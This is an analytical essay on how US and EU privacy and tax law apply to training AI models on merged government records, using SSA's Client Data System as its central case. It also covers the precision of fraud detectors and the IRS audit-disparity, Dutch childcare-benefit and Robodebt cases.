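SSA is building the Client Data System, announced on 30 October 2026, which covers everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. Gibson (2026), in *Without the person's consent*, reports that the system takes no data from other agencies and merges fields that SSA already keeps in several internal systems. These fields include citizenship, yearly earnings, benefit payments, a spouse's Social Security number, the reason a marriage ended, and remarks staff typed after talking to someone.

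SSA wants employees to have "one main location to view information concerning the customer". It says this will keep information consistent between systems, speed up service, especially on claims, and help it plan staffing and workloads. These are good reasons. For example, if someone moved and told only the disability office, a clerk handling their retirement record could still write to the old address. SSA also doesn't need a routine use for its own staff to read the combined record or train a model on it, because the exception for employees covers both.

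SSA needs routine uses to send the records outside the agency. *What Social Security's new system Means for your personal information* (Percival, 2026) lists programme administration, research, security and certain investigations among the permitted purposes. Routine Use 17, which drew the most opposition, lets Homeland Security request records "to identify and locate aliens in the United States".

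A group of attorneys general objected in a letter on 30 November. Gibson puts their number at 23, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Opposess Trump Administration’s Plan* (2026) puts it at 22. The attorneys general argued that putting every number holder's data in one system creates privacy and security risks, that SSA has no authority for the disclosures to Homeland Security, and that several other routine uses are too broad. They wrote that Homeland Security could use any number holder's details for immigration enforcement, even those of people who had never dealt with the immigration system. They asked SSA to withdraw Routine Use 17 or limit it to the identity and location of a specific noncitizen, and to narrow four other routine uses so that recipients would get only the data they needed.

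SSA has a legal basis for part of this. Immigration law has long required agencies to provide what their records show about the identity and location of noncitizens when the proper official asks. That supports giving Homeland Security a particular foreign worker's address, but it is a poor basis for sending Joan's earnings or the reason her marriage ended. The attorneys general therefore had good grounds to ask for the narrower version.

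The timing could also cause trouble. The routine uses took effect on 30 November, the day comments closed, which left SSA no time to consider the comments. Sooknanan had criticised Homeland Security for the same arrangement. SSA's position is better, because in the earlier case the agencies had been sharing data for five months before publishing any notice. Gibson reports 28 comments this time, whereas SSA received over 21,000 on its 2025 notice about sharing with Homeland Security, nearly all of them opposed, according to *SSA flooded with public comments opposing data abuse* by CREW, a watchdog group that opposed the plan. The difference is probably due more to campaigning than to a change in public opinion.

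Research is the permitted purpose most likely to cover training by outsiders. A university that trained a model to study how disability claims develop could argue that this helps SSA run the programme for which it collected the records. A company that trained a commercial product on earnings histories and called it research would have a much weaker case, because its purpose would have to be compatible with the original one even if the agency had published a notice.

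Percival also found problems with correcting the data. People can ask SSA to amend a record, but they may have to make a separate request for each source because the information comes from other systems. The records can include warnings, such as "high-risk," that the notice does not define. SSA already uses a similar label for threats of suicide or violence. Someone wrongly given such a label could eventually have it removed from the database, but a model trained in the meantime might still treat people with similar records as dangerous.

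### Tax returns

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress tightened in 1976, keeps tax returns and the information in them confidential unless Congress has written an exception into the tax code. The IRS can't add an exception by publishing a notice, as an agency can under the Privacy Act by publishing a new routine use.

These exceptions suit narrow projects. IRS employees may use returns when their tax administration duties require it, and contractors may receive them for tax administration work. An IRS model that looks for tax evasion could qualify. Training a model on tax returns to learn how policies affect people's health would not be tax administration, even if IRS staff did it. Congress allows the Census Bureau to use some tax data for statistics, but not to decide individual cases.

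The restriction also applies after tax information passes to another agency. SSA receives wage reports to run its own programmes, and the yearly earnings in Joan's SSA file are still tax information. Section 6103 would apply to those fields in a merged store, and they may be the ones that make it most useful. Tax information stops being confidential only when it can't be associated, directly or indirectly, with a particular taxpayer, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that deleting the identifying details does not by itself achieve this. Joan's sequence of earnings would probably remain confidential even with her name removed.

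Two court decisions from 2026 deal with the addresses that the IRS gave to immigration enforcement. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the appeals court in Washington considered the agencies' written agreement on sharing. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later summarised the ruling, an agreement that only explains how officials will carry out disclosures already required by statute is not a decision that people can challenge in court. That ruling favoured the government, but in February a federal judge found that the IRS had illegally shared confidential taxpayer information, Gibson reports. The two decisions are compatible because a lawful agreement doesn't make every disclosure under it lawful.

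Under the statute, an agency that wants tax information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax generally has to name the taxpayer, give an address and explain why the information is relevant. A developer who wants 150 million returns cannot do this for each taxpayer, so this exception is no use for training, whatever the courts decide about immigration.

The penalties are also heavier than under the Privacy Act, where the maximum is a $5,000 fine. An employee who wilfully discloses a tax return commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years, the sentence Charles Littlejohn received. A taxpayer can also claim $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving any loss.

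### When a contractor does the training

Agencies rarely build large models themselves, so a company would probably be involved. The first question is whether the agency has disclosed the records. Frazier argued that it has as soon as someone enters them into an outside company's AI system. A student's loan file is a record. Courts have held that an agency discloses a record by giving someone access to it, as well as by sending a copy, and one agency did so by putting information on its website. A company whose software receives the loan files has access to them. The Department of Education had published no routine use that would cover this disclosure, and Frazier thought the DOGE staff who entered the data were not department employees.

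The argument works well against a commercial chatbot. It is weaker if the model runs on government computers, which Frazier acknowledged was a "closer question", because the Act forbids disclosure to a person or another agency, and a program on the department's own machine is neither. Frazier answered that the DOGE staff's own access was a disclosure, which returns the dispute to who counts as an employee. If courts accept that borrowed staff are employees, little of the argument remains for a model that stays on the department's computers, and it never applied to a department's permanent staff.

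Training on rented computers is a harder case. In the English Foresight project, Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data. If an American agency made the same arrangement and the controls worked, it would be hard to name anyone who had received the records. But a company that helped prepare the training copy, or whose engineers could open it to fix a fault, would have received them.

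Agencies usually publish a routine use that lets them disclose records to contractors who help run their programmes. If a contractor operates a system of records for an agency, the agency must apply the Privacy Act's requirements to that system, and the contractor's employees face the same criminal penalties as officials. But a training copy may fall outside this rule. If a developer replaces names with sequence numbers and no longer looks people up by name or identifier, the copy may not be a system of records, even though it contains each person's whole history.

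These rules cover in detail who may receive the records but barely address what a company may keep afterwards. A contractor could delete every file on schedule and still have a model trained on them. Whether the Act covers the model depends on whether a model can itself be a record.

Federal purchasing rules address this more directly. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, which directs agencies to write AI contracts that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. The rule applies to contracts from solicitations issued from about October 2025 onwards. If an SSA employee entered Joan's file into a vendor's chatbot under such a contract, the vendor could not train its next public model on it without that consent.

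The OMB memorandum's contract ban on training has several limits. An agency can consent to training, and the people whose records are used have no say. The ban does not cover a private model that the company builds only for the agency. Contracts signed before the memorandum may lack the clause, and no contract protects data that employees enter into a free chatbot on their own accounts. OMB can also withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress. An agency that wanted stronger protection could require by contract that it own the weights, that the company delete its copies, and that an auditor be allowed to check both.

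### What someone could do about unlawful training

If SSA gave Joan's file to a developer without a valid exception, she could sue for damages, but she would have to show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully and that the breach cost her money. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Act's "actual damages" do not include distress. The $1,000 minimum goes only to people who have proved some actual loss. Most people would have no financial loss to prove from unlawful training alone. The need to prove a loss also kept most victims of the OPM theft from receiving any payment. Joan would normally have two years to sue, which is short if nobody announces the training.

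The Privacy Act lets courts order an agency to correct a record or show it to the person, but it does not provide for orders blocking disclosure. Plaintiffs who want to stop a project therefore use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agency actions. In the SAVE case, the government argued that the Privacy Act's own remedies ruled this out. Judge Sooknanan disagreed, relying on a 1988 appeals court decision. If higher courts sided with the government, people could still claim damages afterward, but almost nobody could prevent a training run.

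Even on her view, plaintiffs need a final decision to challenge. In the SAVE case, the published notices counted as one, and so did the launch of the expanded system months earlier without any notice. That should help against an agency that starts training in secret, but plaintiffs would still have to find out, and the Act gives them no general right to be told about work inside an agency.

Proposals to change the law go in opposite directions. The bill to write Executive Order 14243 into statute would strengthen the government's claim that Congress has approved the merger, though it would have less effect on tax returns if it left section 6103 unchanged. EPIC's proposed consent rule would matter most inside agencies, because it would apply even when SSA staff trained models on SSA files, which the Act now allows without anyone's consent. Bloch-Wehba's proposal for independent oversight would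 address secrecy, because an overseer could look for training runs that no plaintiff knows about.

Congress could settle the doubt about notice by amending the 30-day rule to name training expressly, including training by the agency's own staff. Each notice would have to identify the record systems used, the tasks planned for the model and who will hold its weights. People whose records are used could not veto the project, but they would know about it in time to object. If the agency later used the model for something else, a court could compare that use with the purpose stated in the notice.

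## Whether a trained model counts as a personal record

When training ends, the agency has a file of model weights. If the law treats that file as a record about a person whose data was used in training, she can ask what it holds about her and have mistakes corrected, and in Europe she might be able to have it erased. If the law treats the file as software, her rights cover only the database used for training. Neither the Privacy Act nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions weights, so the answer depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote with files and databases in mind.

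### What the Privacy Act calls a record

Under the Privacy Act, a record can be as small as one fact about a person, provided an agency keeps it together with that person's name or another identifier. Almost all the rights in the Act apply only to records in a system of records, so it matters how the agency finds a record. The Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of Rosa Lee's unusual tattoo. If the agency only ever finds the photograph by searching for the company that supplied it, the photograph is not in a system of records, even if Rosa's name is in the file.

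No American court appears to have decided whether a model's weights can meet these definitions. The leading case on retrieval is the D.C. Circuit's *Henke v. United States Department of Commerce* (1996). Henke ran a small earthquake-engineering company that applied for three Commerce Department grants between 1990 and 1992. After it won none, she asked to read the reviews. The department kept the reviews in paper files organized by proposal number, and it had a separate database of administrative details, including each company's contact person. An employee could have searched the database for Henke's name, found her proposal numbers and pulled the files, but the department showed that its staff did not use the database that way.

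The trial judge thought the ability to search by name was enough. Otherwise, he feared, people's rights would "wax or wane" with an agency's habits. The appeals court disagreed because Congress had written "is retrieved", whereas earlier bills would have covered records that "may be retrieved". The judges added that an agency that does look people up can't escape the Act by refusing to admit it. They also said the reason for collecting the information matters, so where an agency such as the FBI gathers information on people mainly to investigate them, even a few searches by name may be enough.

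### Three models under the American rule

Suppose SSA fine-tunes a chatbot on the text of disability files, names included, and caseworkers ask it about Joan Pruitt. This is the strongest case for calling weights a record, because staff retrieve information by her name every day to make decisions about her. SSA could argue that the weights contain no item about Joan and that the chatbot generates each answer anew. That argument is less convincing if the chatbot reliably gives her Social Security number, which it is very unlikely to produce by chance. Errors in other answers would do little to help SSA, since the Act lets people correct records because records can be wrong. But if SSA forbade caseworkers to ask about people by name, and they obeyed, the weights would probably fall outside the Act under *Henke*.

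A model that only scores cases is easier to classify. A caseworker opens Joan's file by her Social Security number, software feeds some of the file's contents into the model, and the model returns a 0.83 risk of overpayment. The weights serve as a formula, and nobody retrieves Joan's old data from them. Once SSA saves the score in her file, though, the score is part of her record, and she can ask to see it. She can't overturn a benefit decision by requesting an amendment under the Act, so she would have to use SSA's appeal process.

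The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, heard a related claim from Gary Jacobs, a bank president. He sued after a news article reported that analysts at the National Drug Intelligence Center had linked him to money laundering. Jacobs argued that the analysts' summary was protected because they had drawn it from records they retrieved, and the court agreed. By the same reasoning, a score or written summary that SSA produces from Joan's file should keep the file's protection.

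Joan's rights are weakest against a model trained on sequences without names. According to APDU, even a detailed file on individuals does not count as records if its only identifiers are random numbers that no longer link back to anyone. If the training copy is outside the Act, the weights almost certainly are too. Her dates could still identify her, though. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy, 2023), a report for Congress, calls this the mosaic effect, in which data without names becomes sensitive again when combined with other information. A court could treat a set of dates as an "identifying particular", but that would stretch a phrase that Congress attached to names, numbers, fingerprints and photographs.

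Joan may have trouble inspecting a model even if it counts as a system of records. *Gutting the Privacy Act* (2021) argues that the Act fails to regulate government data mining because agencies can exempt themselves from its restrictions. For example, agencies may withhold investigatory files from the people described in them, and a fraud model would be trained on such files.

### The European test

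The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds public bodies as well as companies, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has no equivalent of the rule on retrieval by name. Whether the GDPR covers a model's weights depends on whether someone could obtain information about an identifiable person from them.

In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, Europe's national data protection regulators jointly addressed whether a trained model counts as personal data, through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through ordinary queries, even by accident, are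 both insignificant. The assessment has to cover every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the possibility that the model is disclosed by mistake.

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a developer cannot show that a model is anonymous by reporting only a low average. A few people could still be exposed, as in the clinical models that Knolle's team tested. The board also wants developers to document the ratio of training data to model size, which is the starting point for estimating how much a model could store about each person.

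Regulators may ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, so an agency that kept its weights in a secure environment could more easily argue that the model is not personal data. Testing would not help if the model were designed to answer questions about the people in its training data, because the EDPB treats such a model as personal data.

The Hamburg data protection regulator had taken the opposite view five months earlier in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that a language model breaks text into fragments and stores only how often fragments go together. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is information about her. The regulator contrasted these fragments with an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which the EU's highest court has treated as personal data because it points to a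 particular person. It accepted that researchers had made some models reproduce training data, but thought such attacks took disproportionate effort and might be illegal. It also cited the Danish regulator, which had compared a trained model to a statistical report.

The argument that a model holds only fragments would also exclude a page of text, since no single letter is information about anyone but a page of letters can be. The argument that extraction takes too much effort is better, but it fits government models badly. Hamburg reasoned that attackers usually can't check their results because they lack the training data. An agency has that data, so its own staff could check an extracted record in seconds.

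| Model | Privacy Act | EDPB's test | Hamburg's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about named people in its training data | Weights probably covered if staff use it that way | Weights are personal data | Only questions and answers covered |
| Scores cases | Saved scores covered, weights not | Weights covered unless tests show insignificant risk | Only the case data and scores covered |
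| Trained without names | Weights almost certainly not covered | Same test as for the scoring model | Weights not covered |

Other regulators and lawyers have taken positions between these two. In October 2024 the regulator in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, said people may be identifiable from the numbers that AI uses to encode data, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. After the EDPB's opinion, the German federal regulator opened a consultation with a deadline of August 2025 (BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025)). The Swiss law firm Vischer argued in *Language models with and without personal data* that identifying someone from a model takes the right prompt, so whether the model holds personal data in a given application depends on whether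 anyone is likely to use such a prompt there.

Lawmakers nearly adopted a similar rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed treating data as personal only for a holder able to identify the people in it. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), the Commission cited a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that coded data can be personal in certain circumstances. Supporters, including the law firm Noerr in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026), thought the proposal was right in principle. Under it, an agency with everyone's names would have had to protect its model weights as personal data, but a contractor without the names might not have, so the weights could have lost protection when they left the agency.

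The member states agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that drops the new definition, keeps the existing one and adds wording on coded data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The privacy campaign group noyb still thinks the text creates "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the EDPB's test applies for now.

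### Song lyrics in the weights

Courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store patterns, not texts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, holding that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" (translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and that it did not matter how the memorization worked. The judges inferred that the model contained the lyrics by comparing the songs with the outputs, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, notes that they did not need to know what was in the training data.

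A London judge had reached a different result a week earlier in a case the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI. The judge held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, partly because a 3.44-gigabyte model could not hold all of a 220-terabyte dataset. But Getty had not tried to prove that the model had memorized any particular picture, so the two courts ruled on different evidence.

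The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, ordering the music generator Suno to stop storing six works "as parameters or other data structures" inside its model (PPC Land, *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which still contains the picture or song despite discarding detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The OpenAI ruling is under appeal (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*).

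These rulings don't settle data protection law, but they weaken the Hamburg view, since lyrics also go into a model as fragments and the court still found them there. An American judge might use the same reasoning to decide whether weights "contain" Joan's name. The court's method of proof works less well for short facts, because a model that returns three verses of a song has almost certainly memorized them, but one that returns "depression" may have guessed. A claimant would need tests that compare the model's answers about her with its answers about people whom the developer left out of training, and only the developer can run those.

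### Access, correction and erasure

If weights do count as personal data, the rights that follow would be hard to carry out. The Privacy Act entitles Joan to a copy of her record in a comprehensible form, and a list of billions of numbers is not one. The agency would have to question its own model about her, in effect attacking it, and give her the answers, which would vary between attempts and mix facts with guesses. If the agency has kept the training copy, it would be more useful to give her the sequence the model was trained on.

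Correction is harder. If SSA refuses to amend a record, Joan can add a statement of disagreement, which SSA must include whenever it discloses the record. Software could attach her statement to any chatbot answer that names her, but not to the slight influence of a wrong date on everyone's scores. Fixing the weights would require retraining the model or using techniques to remove data from it, which are costly or uncertain. The EDPB suggests developers let people report a memorized fact along with the prompt that produces it, so engineers can reproduce the problem. This would help someone who happened to see the fact, but most people affected would never see it.

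The Privacy Act has no general right to erasure. The GDPR has one, but it doesn't apply where an authority needs the data for a public-interest task assigned to it by law. A tax agency could use that exception to refuse most requests. Someone whose data an agency had used unlawfully would have a stronger claim, and regulators can also act without a request. They can fine the agency or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate.

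On the Hamburg view, none of this applies to the weights, and unlawful training by a developer doesn't make it unlawful for an agency to use the model. The EDPB partly agrees. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but can show that the result is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to later use of the model, although regulators can still punish the training. This gives developers a good reason to make their models anonymous, but it may also let them keep the benefit of unlawful training.

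ICT&health reported that the NHS considered the GDPR inapplicable to England's Foresight project because it had anonymised the training data, and so thought an opt-out unnecessary. It also reported that nobody could remove one person's data. If the NHS is right, 57 million people have no data protection rights against the model. If the records remain identifiable, as medConfidential's example of a mother's three delivery dates suggests, those people have rights that the project had no way to honour.

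The burden of proof also differs. In Europe an agency that claims its model is anonymous has to document why, and breaks the law if it can't. In the United States someone in Joan's position would have to prove how staff use a model she can't see. Henke lost largely because of the department's own description of its practices.

### Regulating outputs instead

Some lawyers think whether a model stores personal data is "the wrong question", as the title of a commentary in the IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* series puts it. The harm to Joan comes when a person reads something about her, so the law could regulate what a model produces about people and not regulate its weights. An agency can log, correct and delete outputs with ordinary tools. The rule would also cover a correct guess about someone who was never in the training data, which a rule about weights would miss.

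A filter on a chatbot's answers works as long as the agency controls the model, but a thief who has the weights can run them without it. If weights are not personal data, their theft might not count as a breach of anyone's records, and the agency might have no duty to tell the people affected. Sending the weights to a contractor might not count as a disclosure either, in which case the Privacy Act's consent rule would not apply.

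Congress could combine the two kinds of rule. It could give people access and correction rights over any output an agency produces about them by name, whether or not staff save it. It could also require agencies to treat weights as records before sharing them outside the agency, unless tests like the EDPB's show that the risk to every person in the training data is insignificant. SSA could then use its model internally under rules its caseworkers already know, and would have to run the expensive tests only if it wanted to share the weights.

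## What such systems could add to accountability

Joan may never find out what a model holds about her, so anyone who wants to train one on her records needs a strong reason. Accountability is one possible reason, but people use the word for three different aims. Ellison and the White House want to catch people who cheat the state. Civil-rights researchers want to expose the state's own errors and bias. Courts, auditors and journalists want to know what officials did and whether it was legal.

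These aims need different records, and some need only simple tools. The simplest is an exact database query, such as a request for everyone who received disability payments in a month when an employer reported wages for them.

| Aim | Records needed | Tool that does most of the work | What a trained model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch people who cheat | Claims joined to wages, deaths and addresses | Plain query, for known kinds of cheating | A ranking of doubtful cases, and leads on schemes nobody has described |
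| Expose errors and bias | Decisions, their outcomes and the people affected, plus cases checked at random | Statistics on a joined table | Simulations of other ways to choose cases |
| Let outsiders check officials | Emails, legal advice, contracts and access logs | Search or retrieval that returns the document | Little, since a finding has to rest on a document |

The last row weakens the open-government argument for merging records, because merged tax, personnel and benefits files contain hardly any emails or legal advice. A government could train a model on every citizen's records without making the public any better able to hold a minister to account.

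### Improper payments and what matching finds

Federal agencies estimated that they made $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments* (April 2026). An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. Overpayments came to $153 billion and underpayments to $10 billion. For most of the rest, agencies lacked the paperwork to tell whether the payment was right.

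GAO (2026) named fraud as only one of the causes of the total, which people often quote as a fraud figure. The health department, for example, attributed the rise in Medicaid's figure to errors in rechecking eligibility and screening providers. The total also leaves out some programmes, including the main cash welfare programme for families, because the health department says the law doesn't let it collect the necessary data. Disability Insurance, which pays Joan, had an estimated $2.3 billion of improper payments, or 1.6% of its spending. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers through the tax system, had $21.1 billion, almost a third of its spending. In 2024, GAO separately estimated fraud at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, so the true amount is very uncertain.

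Data matching already helps the government catch improper payments. Agencies use the Treasury's Do Not Pay service to check payees against lists before sending money. For years the service lacked SSA's full list of deaths. Congress gave it access for a three-year trial, and the Treasury said in January 2025 that the first five months had prevented or recovered $31 million. A law signed in February 2026 makes the access permanent from 27 December. At that pace it would save about $74 million a year, which is worthwhile because the check is cheap, but is only one dollar for every $2,000 in overpayments.

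Matching can also find larger sums, but sometimes only after they have been paid. In September 2022 the Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic unemployment benefits by looking for Social Security numbers that appeared in claims from several states, belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, or came with suspicious email addresses. Recovering such money is much harder than identifying it, and states would have saved far more by running the same checks before they paid.

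All of these were plain queries, so none of this money is evidence for training a model. The agencies lacked a particular file when they needed it, and joining a few fields supplies it where the law allows the match.

### Most of the people a detector flags would be honest

A trained model has a better claim where no single fact gives the cheating away. Suppose that 70 million people claim benefits and 0.5% of them, or 350,000, are cheating. A detector catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest. It finds 315,000 cheats. But there are 69,650,000 honest claimants, and 1% of them is 696,500, so

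share of flags that are right = 315,000 / (315,000 + 696,500) ≈ 31%.

More than two flags in three would fall on an honest person. The result depends mostly on how common cheating is and how often the detector accuses the honest:

| Share of claimants cheating | Honest people wrongly flagged | Cheats found | Honest people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 63,000 | 699,300 | 8% |
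| 0.5% | 1% | 315,000 | 696,500 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 315,000 | 69,650 | 82% |
| 5% | 1% | 3,150,000 | 665,000 | 83% |

If the detector caught 99% of cheats instead of 90%, the share of correct flags would rise only from 31% to 33%. A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. The best model in the Dutch birth contest wrongly flagged about 9% of the people who had no child, and at that rate fewer than one fraud flag in 20 would be correct. An agency could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter cut-off, but it would then miss more cheats.

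Whether 31% precision is good depends on how the flags are used. If caseworkers spent half an hour on each of the roughly one million flags, the work would occupy about 280 people for a year, and nearly a third of their cases would be real, a rate most investigators would welcome. If software froze payments based on the flag alone, it would cut off almost 700,000 honest people.

A second check that uses different evidence can greatly increase the share of accusations that are correct. Suppose a caseworker compares each flagged claim with wage reports, and this confirms 95% of the cheats and wrongly confirms 5% of the honest people. About 299,000 cheats and 35,000 honest people would remain accused, so about 90% of the remaining accusations would be correct. This calculation assumes that the caseworker's errors are independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same wrong date, the second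 check won't catch the error.

Checking the flags also takes staff. Heckman (2026) reported in October, in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce last year and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires. An agency that buys a detector because it has lost its examiners has nobody left to identify the wrong flags.

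A model that brings in more money can also be less accurate. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, described a pilot of a model that picks individual returns for audit. The model would bring in more tax per hour of examiners' time, but more of its audits would find nothing to correct. IRS managers had not decided whether to use it. A budget office would probably choose it over the objections of the people it wrongly selected.

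Fraudsters also adapt. Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer of SSA's inspector general, told Graham in an interview that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (*AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*, 2026). A detector trained on last year's schemes may do worse every year it stays in use.

### Race and tax audits

The best example of using records to expose the state's own conduct is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, or roughly 12 to 17 audits per 1,000 returns compared with about 4 per 1,000.

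The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each person's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the first, someone with an 80% probability counts as eight-tenths of a Black taxpayer and two-tenths of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so the estimated gap is too small. In the second, they fitted a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises and took the difference between its two ends. This estimate is too large if people with distinctively Black names face more audits for some other reason, such as lower incomes. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked that the errors ran in these directions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter rolls in North Carolina, where voters can state their race.

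The researchers then asked why software that was never given anyone's race produced such a gap. Ordinary audits can't answer this, because they reveal cheating only among the people the IRS chose. So the researchers simulated different rules for choosing which EITC claimants to audit, using nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had picked at random and examined almost line by line.

A simulated system selected Black claimants more often than others when it looked for people who had claimed too much in credits, but less often when it looked for the most unpaid tax of any kind. The claimants who owed the most tended to have hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often broke the rules on which children they could claim. The IRS had publicly said that its main EITC programme targeted overclaimed credits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*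 (2022) found that the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest, although misreporting rose steadily with income.

The way the IRS counted success could have made this worse. If a taxpayer didn't answer its letters, the IRS closed the audit as a "change", the same result it recorded for a proven error. GAO warned in 2024 that using past results to plan audits could therefore steer them towards people who tend not to reply. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were among those less likely to reply. A model trained on those results would learn to flag people who are unlikely to reply as likely to have errors on their returns.

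### What the IRS changed

The IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It said it had adjusted how its scoring software uses information about where children live and had begun piloting two other ways of choosing cases. It also cut EITC audits by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, and moved staff to other work, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

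Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap, because those audits caused much of it. Cutting them would not by itself change the disparity among people who claim the credit, where Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were about three to four times as likely to be audited as other claimants. In September 2024 Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024), a group of outside advisers, couldn't tell from the available data whether the changes would work. By May 2025 the IRS still had no results and no target for reducing the disparity, but it agreed to monitor the make-up of its audits every year.

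Joining records helped in this case. The IRS told TIGTA that it had often lacked parents' Social Security numbers, especially those of Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm that a child was theirs and probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. The IRS worked with SSA to fill many of the gaps. The researchers would also have had less need to guess race from names if they could have linked returns to the race people report in the census.

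Training a foundation model would have added little to the study, which needed tax returns, audit results, a random sample and careful statistics. No quantity of other people's records could have replaced the random audits. The harder part was getting access to the data. According to Stanford HAI (2023), confidentiality had long made such research difficult, until President Joe Biden ordered agencies on his first day in office to assess racial equity and Treasury economists agreed to work with the Stanford team. Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term.

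### False accusations in the Netherlands and Australia

Two scandals show what happens when a government pursues cheats with poor evidence and nobody can check it.

In the Netherlands the tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks the claims later. From 2013 its software scored applications for risk, and a non-Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the software did not show why an application had scored high. When they found a fault, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021, and the data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it used nationality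 data.

The software unfairly influenced whom officials suspected, but the all-or-nothing demands for repayment were what ruined parents. Officials chose to make those demands, and the highest administrative court upheld them until 2019. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents, without using an algorithm, because they used the same childcare agency. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents to the reviewers, but parents who had made a small mistake would still have had to repay everything.

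Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. Where the figures seemed to disagree, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their tax record would show A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would seem to have hidden earnings the whole time they were unemployed.

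The software sent out the demands, and people had to disprove them, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government had once pursued about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and at its peak the scheme pursued that many in a week. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that amount. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

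Robodebt shows that record matching can fail even when both records are correct. Matching is inexpensive and transparent, and it works well for finding dead payees. But in Robodebt the tax record covered a year, while the benefit rules applied to each fortnight. Joan could face the same problem if SSA compared her yearly tax return with rules that depend on her monthly earnings. A foundation model trained on yearly totals would also lack the monthly figures, and would have no obvious way to indicate that any it produced were estimates.

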